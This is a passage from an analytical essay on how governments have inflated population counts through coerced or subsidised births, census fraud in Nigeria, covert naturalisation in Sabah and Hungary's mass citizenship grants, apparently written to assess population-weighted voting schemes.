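Many of the children suffered too. *Abortion Ban and the Next Generation's Family Formation Decisions* (Köksal, Balbo and Billari, 2026) cites unofficial estimates that parents abandoned or institutionalised 150,000 to 200,000 children during the ban. The orphanages were dirty and badly understaffed, and children there had high rates of infectious disease and developmental disability.

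Köksal and colleagues also report that Romania's fertility rate averaged about 3.21 from 1967 to 1971, compared with 2.15 in five other Soviet bloc countries. That is about 50% above the neighbours' rate and about 70% above Romania's own earlier rate of 1.9. If births in the country of 100 million rose by similar proportions for five years, it would add roughly 3.7 to 5.2 million children, rather than the 7.5 million added by doubling births in the worked example. Its share would rise from 1.205% to about 1.25% or 1.27%. Romania had one of the harshest birth policies of the twentieth century, and it did not sustain a doubling.

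A similar ban would probably achieve much less today. Ritchie estimates that about 20% of Romanian women of reproductive age had an abortion each year before the decree, whereas the figure in most of Europe and North America is now closer to 1%. Hungary's experience also suggests that Romania was unusual. When Hungary introduced less severe restrictions on abortion in 1974, births rose by 19%, from 156,224 to 186,288, according to Hajdu and Hajdu's *The long-term impact of restricted access to abortion on children's socioeconomic outcomes*.

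### Having children earlier is enough

Researchers disagree about whether Decree 770 made Romanian women have more children over their lives. Geruso and Spears (2026), in *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*, argue that such policies can transform annual birth figures with little effect on lifetime births. A woman who has an unplanned baby in 1968 may avoid having another later. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Can government coerce women into having more babies?* (2026), they compare Romania with neighbouring Bulgaria and find no sizable lasting rise in lifetime births.

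Lyman Stone, a demographer who supports policies to raise birth rates, calls this completely wrong. Stone (2026), in *Coercive Pronatalism Worked And Was Evil*, compares Romania with the average of several neighbours and accounts for how old women were when the rules applied to them. The women most exposed to the decree had more children over their lives than women of the same age in any of those countries. His comparison is the more careful of the two, because a single neighbour is unreliable evidence of what would have happened without the ban. But it doesn't show that the extra births would have continued without force, and Stone agrees that the policy stopped working once Romania repealed it.

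This argument hardly matters for a count on a single day. A baby born in 1968 instead of 1972 adds one person to a count held in 1970, even if the mother has the same number of children in the end. A government that wanted to win such a count would only have to persuade or force people to have children earlier, even if births collapsed the day after the count. Evidence that birth policies mostly change the timing of births therefore suggests that they could inflate the count.

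The decree's results are less encouraging about whether values are passed on. The first children born after the ban were 22 when Romanians overthrew Ceaușescu in December 1989. The regime wanted larger families, but research by Federico Gutierrez, described in the Global Labor Organization's *Romanian evidence on fertility preferences*, finds that parents' experience of the ban reduced their children's own desire for children.

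The new children weren't representative of the country either. Pop-Eleches (2006), in *The Impact of an Abortion Ban on Socioeconomic Outcomes of Children*, found that they did better than average at school and work, because urban, educated women had been the most likely to have abortions before the ban. When a government forces births, the added children are born to people who were avoiding having them, and those parents may be the ones who agree with the government least. All of this is a reason to doubt that t would be close to 1, though it isn't direct evidence about extrapolated volitions.

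### What money can buy

A government that won't use force can ask people to have more children or pay them to do so. Some politicians in southern India have asked, with parliamentary seats in mind. Anderson (2026), in *Monetary Incentives Increase Fertility*, a short article from the Institute for Family Studies, examines 17 countries that recently introduced large cash benefits for families. The countries spent an extra 0.7% of GDP on average, and fertility rose by about 9%.

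In the country of 100 million, a 9% rise would mean 135,000 more births a year. After five years the country would have 675,000 more children, and its share would have risen from 1.205% to 1.213%. Each extra child would cost about five times the country's annual GDP per person, because most of the money would go to families who would have had their children anyway.

Anderson also cites earlier research in which a benefit worth 4% of GDP per person for each child went with about 1% more births. This implies a cost of about four years of GDP per person for each extra birth, close to the estimate above. The true cost may be higher, because the institute favours this kind of policy and comparing countries before and after they introduce one can't rule out other causes.

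Stone thinks that new tax breaks and allowances also helped raise births in Romania. The rate of fifth births rose by 53% between 1966 and 1970, even though women who already had four children could still get legal abortions. His explanation is plausible, but these women also faced tighter restrictions on contraceptives and a state that was policing pregnancy, so the increase doesn't isolate the effect of money. Country Studies reports that the government increased its spending on incentives by 470% between 1967 and 1983, while the birth rate fell by 40%.

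Hungary has tried to raise births with generous subsidies and without a ban. AEI's *Hungary's fertility outcomes highlight pro-natal policy limitations* cites researchers who conclude that the country's fertility rate rose largely because the trend towards later parenthood slowed, not because women had more children overall. Marginal Revolution notes that a baby bust has followed the boom. As with Romania, this would disappoint a government that wanted a larger population, but it might suit one that only needed more people on a certain date.

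### Surrogates and artificial wombs

Very rich people can pay surrogates, women who carry a pregnancy for someone else, and so have far more children than a couple normally could. In 2018, a Thai court gave a Japanese businessman custody of thirteen children whom surrogates had carried for him. But even a billionaire who had a hundred children this way would add only one person for every 83 million already alive.

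Even if a state spent more, surrogacy wouldn't remove the main limit on births, because each pregnancy still occupies a woman for nine months. Allowing for a few twins, 1.5 million extra births a year would require nearly 1.5 million surrogates a year. A rich country could hire them abroad and grow without its own women having to bear more children. If some of those surrogates put off having their own children, other countries' numbers would fall a little.

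An artificial womb that could carry a baby from conception to birth would remove that limit, but nobody has built one for humans. In 2017, researchers in Philadelphia kept premature lambs alive for up to four weeks in bags of fluid. Their device is meant to save premature babies and takes over only late in pregnancy, so having a child would still require a pregnancy.

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) expects this to change after AGI (AI that can do roughly everything people can) arrives. A country could then grow very fast by using artificial wombs and robots to raise the children, or by creating digital citizens. Forethought warns that if an international AI project gave each person one vote, whichever country grew fastest could seize power.

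Biological children would still be a slow way to add people. If the country of 100 million built 100 million artificial wombs and used each once, it would double its population in about nine months and hold 2.4% of the world total. It would need 8.1 billion wombs to reach a majority in a single round.

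## Nigeria: censuses inflated for seats and revenue

Inventing people on a census return is much quicker than raising births, and Nigerian politicians have accused one another of doing it since shortly after independence from Britain in 1960. The country then had three regions, each dominated by a different people and party: the Hausa-Fulani in the mostly Muslim North, the Igbo in the East and the Yoruba in the West.

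A region's population already affected its political power before independence. A colonial census in 1952–53 found 55% of the population in the North. The constitution of 1954 then gave the North half the seats in the federal parliament, and the East and West shared the other half (Obono and Omoluabi, 2014, *Technical and political aspects of the 2006 Nigerian population and housing Census*). Seats were still allocated by population after independence, so a region with most of the people could hope to control parliament by itself.

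In 1969, after the discovery of oil, General Yakubu Gowon's military government took control of oil revenue and divided it by a formula based partly on population. Nwauche (2002) notes in *The 1999 Nigerian Constitution* that the current constitution still lists population among the criteria for dividing federal revenue. The regions therefore faced a prisoner's dilemma over both seats and revenue.

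Towns and neighbourhoods had their own reasons to influence the count, because the government used it to decide where to provide services. One man told the historian Gerardo Serra that before the 1963 census his father saw residents of Lagos Island break public taps and carry tombstones back to a former cemetery that had become a playground. They apparently wanted enumerators to think the area needed more amenities.

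### Three counts in eleven years

Serra and Jerven's *Contested Numbers* gives the regional totals below, in millions. The yearly growth rates are calculated from those totals, assuming that the first count describes mid-1953, the 1962 count came nine years later, and the 1963 count came ten years and four months after the first. The West includes the Mid-Western Region, which separated from it in 1963.

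| Region | 1952–53 | 1962 (withdrawn) | 1963 | Yearly growth to 1962 | Yearly growth to 1963 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 16.84 | 22.02 | 29.81 | 3.0% | 5.7% |
| East | 7.22 | 12.33 | 12.39 | 6.1% | 5.4% |
| West | 6.09 | 10.52 | 12.80 | 6.3% | 7.5% |
| Lagos | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.67 | 5.8% | 9.0% |
| Nigeria | 30.42 | 45.32 | 55.67 | 4.5% | 6.0% |

The 1962 count put the North at 49% of the population, which threatened its majority in parliament. The National Population Commission's *Census Enumeration* records that southern politicians applauded the result and northern politicians rejected it. The federal census officer thought the East's returns were too high. Eastern politicians alleged that officials in the North kept counting after everyone else had stopped. The East's premier later said these officials had added nine million people.

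The prime minister, Abubakar Tafawa Balewa, who belonged to the North's ruling party, cancelled the results and ordered a recount. The recount, in November 1963, put the North back above half of the population, with 54%. Michael Okpara, by then the East's premier, called the new figures "worse than useless".

### Why the growth was impossible

A country with 50 births a year for every 1,000 people, which is about as high as national birth rates go, would grow by only 5% a year without immigration, even if nobody died. Nigeria's reported growth of 6% a year would have required millions of immigrants. Country Studies' *Census History* puts the growth at 5.8% a year and calls it virtually impossible.

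Between the 1962 census and the recount eighteen months later, the North's count rose by 7.8 million people, or 35%, while the East's rose by only 0.5%. The North's 1962 figure had implied believable growth of 3% a year since the colonial census, but the growth implied by the East's and West's figures was not believable. This suggests that the two southern regions inflated their numbers first and the North caught up in the recount, although the 1962 count could also have missed many northerners.

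The North's final share was within two percentage points of its 1952–53 share. The East had gained most from the withdrawn count, and its share fell from 27% back to 22%.

### How officials checked the 1963 count

The organisers tried to make cheating harder. The 1962 count had lasted two weeks, which gave people time to travel and be counted twice, so they limited the recount to four days. Enumerators had to see each person and stain their thumb. In a sample of thirty small areas in each census district, an inspector from another region worked beside the local enumerator.

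Officials then compared three totals. The full enumeration found 60.1 million people, the estimate from the sample areas was 53.7 million, and a count two weeks earlier of houses and their usual residents had found 47.0 million. About 61% of the people in the official total of 55.7 million came from the enumeration, 21% from the sample and 19% from the house count.

Okpara claimed that northern officials had learned in advance which supposedly secret sample areas would be checked. Eastern inspectors had reported enumerators counting travellers in markets without staining their thumbs, and accepting husbands' word for the number of women in seclusion. In some northern districts, enumerators had recorded more than 900 people in a day, though the limit was supposed to be about 600.

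Ahmadu Bello, the North's premier, answered that enumerators who failed to see women would count too few of them. He also said that eastern enumerators working in the North had no reason to inflate its figures, and he accused the East of refusing to cut the totals of districts that had failed the tests.

The checks don't show clearly which region inflated its count more. By Okpara's figures, 28% of northern districts failed every statistical test, compared with 7% in the East. But the full enumeration exceeded the earlier house count by 38% in the East and only 18% in the North. The smaller gap doesn't prove that the northern count was accurate, because officials who inflated both counts would also have produced similar totals.

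The East sued the federal government in May 1964. The Supreme Court of Nigeria held in *Attorney General, Eastern Nigeria vs Attorney General of the Federation* (1964) that the claim disclosed no cause of action and that the court had no jurisdiction, so the disputed figures stood. The National Population Commission conceded in the Federal Republic of Nigeria Official Gazette's *Legal Notice on Publication of 2006 Census Final Results* (2009) that the figures were not technically defensible and that people often called them "negotiated".

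### An annulled count and a surprisingly low one

Gowon's government held another census in 1973. The provisional total was 79.8 million, with 51.4 million (64%) in the northern states. This implied that since 1963 the north had grown by about 5.6% a year and the south by 0.9%. Obafemi Awolowo, a leading Yoruba politician, attacked the results in a text published by the Nigerian Tribune. He pointed out that the Western State had supposedly shrunk by 0.62% a year while the North-Eastern State grew by 7.04%, and that more people had been moving south than north.

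General Murtala Muhammed, who took power in a coup in 1975, cancelled the results, so officials kept using the 1963 figures as the base for population estimates.

The 1973 census board had 27 members, about half of them representing individual states. R. K. Udo, whom Nwauche quotes, wrote that these representatives believed "their main duty was to protect the interest of their state". They expected other states to inflate their counts, so they tried to make sure their own did not miss out.

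For the next census, in November 1991, the government appointed a chairman and only seven commissioners. It chose them for their professional qualifications and gave them zones based on workload, so nobody on the board represented a state. A new law punished census workers who falsified returns with up to three years in prison. State officials who discussed their state's figures without permission faced at least five years.

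The 1991 count found 89 million people. According to Population Reference Bureau's *Results Trickle Out From the Nigerian Census* (2007), this was more than 20 million below government estimates and led to calls for a recount. But a 1963 figure that was much too high would explain the shortfall. Planners at first assumed growth of 2.5% a year, which would have raised the official 1963 total of 55.7 million to 111 million by 1991. Working backwards from 89 million at the same rate gives about 45 million for 1963, 11 million fewer than the official total.

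The smaller board may well have helped. Soldiers governed Nigeria during both the 1973 and 1991 censuses, so military rule alone can't explain why one total was so high and the other so low. Obono and Omoluabi report that neutral demographers judged the 1991 results fairly accurate. Many Nigerians still disputed them. A constitutional conference rejected them in the mid-1990s, and the government didn't formally accept the final results until 1997.

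### Full forms and missing forms in 2006

The 1999 constitution brought back a commissioner for every state. Before the next census, in March 2006, the commission moved these commissioners and many senior staff away from their home states, and the government left questions about religion and ethnicity off the form. Printers abroad produced forms with barcodes and a shade of colour that only the official scanners could recognise, so that photocopies would fail. Enumerators were supposed to count only people they saw and to take their thumbprints.

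Obono and Omoluabi, who helped monitor the census for the European Union, describe how local politics influenced it despite these safeguards. Commissioners oversaw recruitment in their home states before they moved. Federal money arrived late, so local governments fed, housed and paid many of the workers whose figures would affect those governments' funding.

The trouble began when the commission mapped the country for the census. It planned about 350,000 enumeration areas, each small enough for one team, but fieldworkers drew 662,180, three times as many as in 1991, often by overestimating how many people lived there. Some communities thought that more areas would bring them more electoral wards.

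Then officials began asking for more forms. Four state governors sent private jets to the capital to collect them, although the commission had delivered 95% of the forms before the count. Police arrested one local census official for allegedly selling forms for a million naira. Three weeks later, every state was returning unused forms. The total was more than a million, which suggests officials had hoarded them.

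The completed forms contain the best evidence of invented people. Each had room for eight names, so filling every line was the easiest way to add people without needing a second form. In surveys, about 5% of Nigerian households have exactly eight members. In samples of the census forms, the proportion reached 67% in Katsina State, in the north, and 100% in some enumeration areas of Ogun State, in the south-west.

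In a trial census the year before, households had averaged 6.2 people, compared with 5.1 in surveys. If the number of households was right, the larger average would raise the total by about 22%. The commission's demographers knew about the problem and had a method for correcting it, so the published results may not contain an error that large.

Some double counting may have been accidental. The form allowed a household to list an absent head, so a man with three wives in different towns could appear once where he slept and twice more as an absentee. Officials could remove the extra entries later only if they processed the forms correctly.

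In June 2006 the commission carried out a post-enumeration survey, in which a separate team returns to a sample of areas soon after the census and compares its own list of residents with the original. Names missing from the census reveal an undercount, and census names that the second team can't find may be duplicates or inventions. The method works poorly if local officials know which areas the team will visit, or if people who travelled home for the census have already left. The commission's final report mentions the survey but doesn't give its results.

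### Lagos against Kano

The final total of 140,431,790, which implied growth of 3.18% a year since 1991, was easier to believe than earlier ones. But Quartz's *The story of how Nigeria's census figures became weaponized* points out that the states had kept almost exactly the same shares of the population for fifteen years, which is implausible in a country with so much migration.

The fiercest dispute was over which state had the most people. The commission put the population of Kano, the largest state in the north, at 9,401,288 and that of Lagos, which contains the country's biggest city, at 9,113,605. Lagos State's own survey, run alongside the census, found 17,553,924 people, Akoni reported in the newspaper Vanguard. If that number had replaced the official one, Lagos's share of the national population would have risen from 6.5% to 11.8%.

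Bola Tinubu, then governor of Lagos, called for a recount, according to Population Reference Bureau's *Objections Surface Over Nigerian Census Results* (2007). The commission argued that people mistake crowded streets for a large resident population, since many who work in a city centre live elsewhere. This is reasonable for parts of Lagos, but it doesn't show that the official figure was right. Lagos's own survey isn't a neutral check either, because the state stood to gain from a high result.

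Kano's official total raises questions because it has 111 males for every 100 females, compared with 107 in Lagos and 103 nationally. Counting men who didn't exist could produce that ratio, but so could male migrants looking for work, or enumerators missing women who lived in seclusion.

Nigeria has special tribunals to hear objections to census results for particular local areas, set up under a 1991 law quoted in Judy Legal's *Chairman NPC v Chairman Ikere Local Govt*. Lagos brought nineteen cases. In 2013, seven years after the 2006 census, a tribunal voided fourteen of the local results and dismissed five complaints for lack of proof, according to Channels Television's *Court Cancels 2006 Census Results Of 14 Councils In Lagos* (2013).

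The tribunal also ordered a recount, but such orders probably had little effect. BusinessDay reports that Abraham Yisa, who chaired one of the tribunals, told reporters that ordering recounts was outside his tribunal's mandate. Yet The Tide (2013) reports that Yisa voided the figure of 219,787 for Asari-Toru, an area in Rivers State, and ordered a recount there. Asari-Toru had won a similar order over the 1991 census, and the commission acknowledged that nobody had carried it out.

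### Deliberate inflation or poor administration

Serra and Jerven find that most scholars blame systematic inflation for Nigeria's unreliable census figures. But the demographer Paul Olusanya argued in the 1980s that underdevelopment and mass illiteracy would have spoiled the figures even without political rivalry. Many adults didn't know their ages, for example, and the state had few trained staff.

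Others argue that the colonial censuses missed people, which would make later growth look too fast. They are partly right. Tax riots disrupted the 1931 census in the East, locusts disrupted it in the North, and many people avoided colonial enumerators because they expected to be taxed. Harold Smith, a former colonial official, instead accused the British of inflating the North's figures in 1952 to give it a majority, but his claim remains disputed.

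But the 1963 total could be right only if earlier undercounting was enormous. With growth of 3% a year, Nigeria would already have had 41 million people in 1953, and the colonial census would have missed more than a quarter of them. The 1991 census would also have to be more than 20 million too low. The 1963 figure was much more likely inflated, though nobody can say exactly by how much or divide the blame precisely among the regions.

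Weak administration explains much of how the inflation happened. *Report on Management Capability* (Oladosu, 2005) found that the commission left the workers drawing the 2006 maps unpaid for months and failed to apply lessons from 1991. Those workers then depended on local politicians. Better funding and supervision would have removed some opportunities to cheat, though the states would still have wanted high numbers.

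The commentator Lles Leba proposed changing the incentive by making states pay the federal government according to their population. Obono and Omoluabi reply that this could bring back the undercounting of colonial times.

### Twenty years without a count

President Muhammadu Buhari's government scheduled a census for May 2023, then postponed it days beforehand and left the new date to the next president, Tinubu, who had rejected the official figure for Lagos when he was its governor. allAfrica's *Nigeria Hits 20 Years Without Census* (June 2026) reported that the count was still on hold, with general elections due in 2027. Nigeria's governments have kept promising a new census, unlike Lebanon's leaders, who have refused to hold one since 1932.

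*Nigeria cannot plan for population it does not count, says NPC* (Kehinde, 2026) reports that the commission's chairman, Aminu Yusuf, called in July for a census that makes more use of technology. Better equipment might catch duplicates, but local officials hoarded forms in 2006 even though that census used scanners and satellite images.

Later that month Senator Victor Umeh promised a law requiring a census every ten years, according to The Nigerian Observer's *NASS to push bill for fixed 10-year census cycle* (2026). A fixed schedule would make winning any one count less valuable, because a state that lost out would wait only ten years for a correction. It would also give every state a date to prepare for.

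Nigerians may also find it hard to agree on what to count. *Religious population claims* (Hassan-Wuyo, 2026) reports that in August Joseph John Hayab, who chairs the Northern Christian Association, demanded that the next census record religion. He wants official figures to settle competing claims about the size of each faith. The government left religion out of the 2006 census because it feared that religious groups would also compete to inflate their numbers.

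## Sabah and Hungary: citizenship granted in bulk

A government can increase a group's numbers without waiting for births by giving citizenship to people who are already alive. Lebanon naturalised a large group by a single decree in 1994, and Hungary has openly offered citizenship to ethnic Hungarians abroad since 2010. In Sabah, a Malaysian state on Borneo, several former officials say they did something similar in secret.

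### The allegation in Sabah

Malaysia has a Muslim majority, but Sabah has many Christians. In 1985 a party led mainly by Christians, Parti Bersatu Sabah (PBS), won control of the state. The United Malays National Organisation (UMNO), the Muslim party that dominated the federal government, wanted to take Sabah from PBS.

"IC" stands for identity card. Malaysian citizens carry a blue one, which election officials in Sabah accepted as enough to register a voter. The allegation known as Project IC is that officials gave blue cards to Muslim immigrants, mostly from the Philippines and Indonesia, who didn't qualify for them, then added them to the electoral roll and told them to vote against PBS (Santos, *What is Project IC and why is PBS bringing it up again?*, 2022). Some people call the scheme "Project Mahathir" after Mahathir Mohamad, prime minister from 1981 to 2003, who denies any part in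 it.

Weak record-keeping would have made this easy. Many people born in Sabah had no birth certificate, so the registration department accepted a sworn statement that the applicant was born there. Frank points out in *Project Mahathir* (2006) that some Muslim peoples live on both sides of the border and speak the same languages, so officials could hardly tell a local applicant from a foreign one.

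### Fifty years of growth

Sabah's population has grown more than fivefold since 1970.

| Census | Population | Average yearly growth since the previous census |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 653,604 | – |
| 1980 | 955,712 | 3.9% |
| 1991 | 1,734,685 | 5.6% |
| 2000 | 2,468,246 | 4.0% |
| 2010 | 3,206,742 | 2.7% |
| 2020 | 3,418,785 | 0.6% |

Sabah's growth of 5.6% a year was almost as fast as the growth Nigeria reported between its 1950s and 1963 censuses, and births can't explain either rate. Many of the extra people in Nigeria's count probably didn't exist, but Sabah's were immigrants who had come by sea or across a land border.

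Many people came to Sabah for reasons unrelated to elections. War in the southern Philippines drove thousands of families there in the 1970s, and others came to work. A former official testified that his unit registered 73,000 Filipino refugees between 1976 and 1985, according to New Sabah Times' *Berjaya govt let 73,000 refugees into Sabah* (2013).

The census also counts people who don't claim to be citizens. A table published by Asia Pacific Forum shows 889,779 non-citizens in Sabah in 2010, or 28% of the population, which leaves 2.3 million citizens. If everyone in the state in 1970 had been a citizen, the number of citizens would have grown by 3.2% a year, which is fast but possible through births alone. The overall growth therefore can't show how many people received cards improperly.

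The growth of particular groups looks more suspicious. According to official figures that PBS gave a later inquiry, the Kadazandusun and Murut, indigenous peoples who include many Christians, increased by 162% from 1970 to 2000 (3.3% a year), while Malays increased by 1,552% (9.8% a year). The inquiry called the figures credible but never asked the Statistics Department to verify them (The Star's *RCI report*, 2014). Some of the Malay increase could also have come from Malaysians who moved from other states or from people who changed how they described themselves to the census.

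### What the judge found in Likas

Chong Eng Leong, a surgeon, stood for PBS in the Likas constituency in March 1999 and lost to Yong Teck Lee, a former chief minister. Chong asked the High Court to overturn the result. In June 2001 Justice Muhammad Kamil bin Awang declared the electoral roll illegal and the election void.

Muhammad Kamil's *Phantoms on the Roll in Sabah*, an abridged version of the judgment, describes objections to 4,585 names on the Likas roll, many of them based on doubtful identity cards. The Election Commission had told its officers to reject such objections unless the voter had died or lost the right to vote, so nobody held a hearing. The officer who registered voters admitted that he didn't check their cards or citizenship papers. Three people convicted in 1996 of possessing fake cards were still on the roll.

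Evidence about the scale of the problem was weaker. PBS secretary-general Radin Malleh testified that he had received a box containing the names and doubtful card numbers of 40,000 people. He said 31,845 of the names appeared on Sabah's 1998 roll, including 2,975 in Likas. The judge thought the cases he had heard might be "the tip of the iceberg", but the court didn't check every name on the list.

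The judge voided the election because the roll was illegal. He didn't have to work out how anyone had voted, and he didn't rule that illegal voters had won Yong the seat. *For the record* (Sikayun, 2001), a letter from Yong's lawyer, corrected a news report that said the judge had.

He also wrote that there was "not an iota of evidence" of an agreement between federal ministers and their allies in Sabah to register non-citizens. He thought that people selling cards for 300 ringgit each had used Mahathir's name to make the trade look official. His finding is hard to dismiss as deference to the government, because he revealed in the same judgment that someone had telephoned to tell him to throw out the petitions without a hearing.

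### What five officials told the inquiry

In 2012 the federal government set up a Royal Commission of Inquiry into illegal immigration in Sabah. Its five members heard 211 witnesses in 2013, and the government published their report in December 2014.

The most important witnesses were five former officers of the National Registration Department, which issues identity cards. Kee Dzulkifli said he was on a task force that issued more than 100,000 cards to immigrants. He said officials also issued about 200,000 birth certificates. Yakop Damsah said he had signed as many as 40,000 cards at a government house in Kuala Lumpur and that officials told the recipients to vote for UMNO.

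Ramli Kamarudin, who ran the department's Sabah office from 1993 to 1995, described a smaller and more targeted operation. He said that two weeks before a state election, the deputy home minister, Megat Junid, told him to give migrants temporary receipts that would let them vote. Officials coached the migrants and took the receipts back afterwards. They issued only 200 receipts, but Ramli said up to ten seats were involved. A few votes can matter in a close constituency, so a government that can choose where its new voters register needs far fewer of them.

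Malay Mail (2014) reported that Mahathir testified he hadn't heard of Project IC "until recently" and blamed government officers for issuing cards illegally. His former political secretary and a former chief minister of Sabah also denied involvement. Megat Junid had already died.

The commission gave some weight to the five officers' evidence, but warned that nobody had cross-examined them. According to Malaysiakini's *Commission*, it concluded that Project IC had "more likely than not" existed. It also wrote that the officers' evidence pointed to a secret exercise "in pursuit of a political agenda", apparently ordered by the officers' political superiors.

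Police witnesses, however, said that all the evidence pointed to profit. They had questioned 94 suspects, 24 of them from the registration department. A card cost between 50 and 1,400 ringgit, and the trade brought in about 11 million ringgit. The commission complained that the police had not looked for other motives once they found a financial one. This criticism is fair, because an official can take money for a card that a politician also wants him to issue.

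When the government's chief secretary, Ali Hamsa, released the report, he said it raised no political issues and that the question of Project IC "did not arise". The report contradicts him, but it doesn't name anyone responsible. *The Sabah RCI report in a nutshell* (Anand, 2014) notes that the commission's terms of reference didn't require it to.

### How many voters, and for whom

The commission was certain that non-citizens were on Sabah's electoral roll but said "their exact numbers are uncertain". Registration officials told it they considered 113,850 identity cards problematic. Ong Kian Ming, an opposition politician who had studied the roll, testified that 49,000 of the holders were registered to vote. Lim's *The RCIIIS was a total cop-out on the fundamental question* cites Chong's much higher estimate of about 200,000 unqualified voters. Sabah had just over a million voters, so the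 two figures are roughly 5% and 20% of the roll. Ong's figure is better documented but leaves out anyone whose false papers went unnoticed.

Frank reports another estimate of the excess. The 1999 roll listed 150,000 locally born voters with birth dates from 1952 to 1960, but Sabah's locally born population grew by only 120,000 in those years. If 80% of those 120,000 people registered, there should have been about 100,000 voters, so a third of the voters listed would be foreigners. But population growth is births minus deaths, so more than 120,000 babies must have been born. The estimate therefore probably exaggerates the number of foreigners, unless most of the deaths were among those babies.

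Frank also describes research published in 2005 by the political scientist Kamal Sadiq, who argued that legalising illegal immigrants had become a "preferred strategy of the dominant Malay parties". Politicians helped immigrants become citizens and expected their votes in return. More Muslims on the electoral roll would strengthen UMNO, and poor records made it possible to add them. Sadiq's account explains why a ruling party might prefer foreigners to some of its own citizens, and it fits the officers' testimony, but it doesn't show who gave the orders.

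The new voters alone didn't win Sabah for UMNO. PBS won the 1994 state election despite everything the officers described, and lost power soon afterwards because several of its elected members changed sides.

### Hungary offers passports openly

Hungary lost much of its territory under the Treaty of Trianon in 1920, and more than two million ethnic Hungarians now live in neighbouring countries. On 26 May 2010, soon after Viktor Orbán's Fidesz party won a large majority, parliament approved a simplified procedure that let them become citizens without moving to Hungary. A later election law let them vote.

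In December 2017 Hungary's deputy prime minister, Zsolt Semjén, announced the millionth new citizen. About 870,000 of the new citizens lived in neighbouring countries and 132,000 elsewhere, according to Pulse Kenya's *Hungary says millionth passport granted to new citizens abroad*. Hungary had 9.8 million people, so in seven years it had gained citizens equal to a tenth of its population. The country in the earlier example would need nearly seven years of doubled births to grow by that proportion.

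The government said it was repairing a historical injustice. The Consulate General of Hungary in Toronto's *Simplified Hungarian Naturalization* cites a constitutional responsibility towards Hungarians abroad. XpatLoop's *Local Opinion* (2017) summarises a columnist who wrote that the law had restored the symbolic unity of a nation that Trianon tore apart. A defence of the policy in Euronews (2015) points out that Hungary had modelled its citizenship law on Romania's, and that almost every EU country lets citizens abroad vote.

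Critics replied that Orbán was trying to win votes, and that it was unfair to give the vote to people who paid no income tax in Hungary. Both sides may be right about the motive. The historical argument is a good reason to offer passports but a weaker reason to offer votes, which a country can withhold from citizens who have never lived there.

### What the postal votes were worth

Hungary's parliament has 199 seats. Voters elect 106 members in individual constituencies and the other 93 from national party lists. Citizens without a Hungarian address vote by post and only for a list. Hungarian Conservative's *Citizenship and Voting Rights in the Hungarian Diaspora* calculates that a resident therefore has more than three times as much influence as a non-resident, and argues that non-residents' votes make no visible difference to results.

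Árpád János Potápi, a Fidesz politician, made a similar prediction before the 2014 election, telling reporters that voters abroad would decide two or three seats at most and "by no means influence the outcome", according to Daily News Hungary's *Over half a million get Hungarian citizenship since 2010*. Wetzel and Debisso (2014), one of whom was the official responsible for Hungarians abroad, report that only 118,263 new citizens registered for that election, less than a quarter of those naturalised.

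More than 90% of postal voters chose Fidesz in 2014, 2018 and 2022. The party would have won all three elections without them, but perhaps not the two-thirds majority that let it change the constitution without other parties' votes. In both 2014 and 2018 it won exactly 133 seats, the minimum for that majority, so if postal votes supplied even one of those seats, Fidesz would have fallen short without them. In 2022 it won 135 seats, two more than it needed.

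Orbán's Fidesz party lost the April 2026 election, winning 52 seats to 141 for Péter Magyar's Tisza party, according to Political Capital (2026), a Budapest research institute. By then 494,244 people had registered to vote by post, and they cast 335,595 valid votes. Diplomacy & Trade (2026) reports that 84.23% of those votes went to Fidesz and 13.82% to Tisza.

Postal votes made up about 5.3% of all list votes. Without them, Fidesz's share of the list vote falls from 38.6% to 36.1%. If list seats were proportional to list votes, that difference would amount to two or three of the 93 seats. The real gain was probably smaller, because Hungary also counts leftover constituency votes when it allocates list seats. Either way, the million new citizens added far too few seats to keep the government that had naturalised them in power.

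### Moving people and moving papers

A state would gain nothing from these grants under per-person weighting. Under per-state weighting, the result depends on whether the state reports its citizens or its residents.

Most of Hungary's new citizens stayed in their home countries, so a count of residents would not add them to Hungary's total. A count of citizens would, raising Hungary's share of the world's population from about 0.118% to 0.130%. Their home countries could also count them, so about a million people would be counted twice unless someone compared the lists. Sabah's immigrants would raise a count of residents as soon as they arrived, and their identity cards would matter only in a count of citizens.

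Moving people also leaves a more lasting change. Immigrants have children who grow up in the country, and an honest government can't easily tell these families from neighbours with similar papers. Frank doubted that Sabah could check everyone or send the foreigners home, partly because its economy depends on them. Hungary's parliament could take the vote away from non-residents by changing a law. Hungary also counts non-residents' ballots separately, so anyone can calculate what they contributed to the result. In Sabah, where new voters used the same polling stations as everyone else, people still dispute whether there were 49,000 of them or 200,000.

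The sponsor also needs the newcomers to agree with it. If Hungary's postal voters had supported Fidesz at the same rate as other voters, about 36%, they would have added nothing to its share. The officials who allegedly coached migrants in Sabah seem to have understood that newcomers might not support their sponsor. Hungary's government could rely on gratitude, though postal voters' support still fell from more than 90% to 84%.

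Hungarians who had moved abroad but kept an address at home were a different electorate, voting in person at embassies and consulates. An exit poll reported in Daily News Hungary's *Diaspora voters back Tisza exit poll* found that they favoured Tisza. After officials added the votes from these missions and from people voting away from their home districts, Tisza had four more seats than on election night, according to Daily News Hungary's *Hungary election 2026* (2026).

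## Lebanon: a 1932 count that has never been repeated

Lebanon divides power among its religious communities, but its governments have avoided counting their members. The last census was in 1932, under French rule. Since then, politicians have fought over who is Lebanese.

### How religion came to decide who governs

Mount Lebanon was an Ottoman province in the nineteenth century. Its main communities were the Maronites, who are Christians in communion with Rome, and the Druze, whom Lebanon counts as Muslims. After the two fought a war in 1860, European powers pressed the Ottomans to appoint a Christian governor and a council representing six communities (Jaulin 2009, *Démographie et politique au Liban sous le Mandat*).

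France took control after the First World War and in 1920 added the coastal cities, the Bekaa valley and the south to a province that was at least two-thirds Christian. The resulting country was about half Christian. Émile Eddé, a Maronite politician who wanted a clear Christian majority, later proposed giving the mostly Muslim city of Tripoli to Syria, which would have raised the Christian share of the population without adding any Christians.

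The 1926 constitution divided power among the communities in proportion to their size. Henry de Jouvenel, the French high commissioner, expected this to be temporary.

### One census with four possible results

Muslim leaders asked for the 1932 census because they hoped it would give them a fairer share of power. The count was chaotic. One Muslim leader urged Shia and Druze to register as Sunnis, and another asked officials to count him as Syrian. Afterwards, the Maronite patriarch complained that officials had registered Iraqis, Syrians and Palestinians as Lebanese, and Muslim leaders made the same complaint about Armenian refugees.

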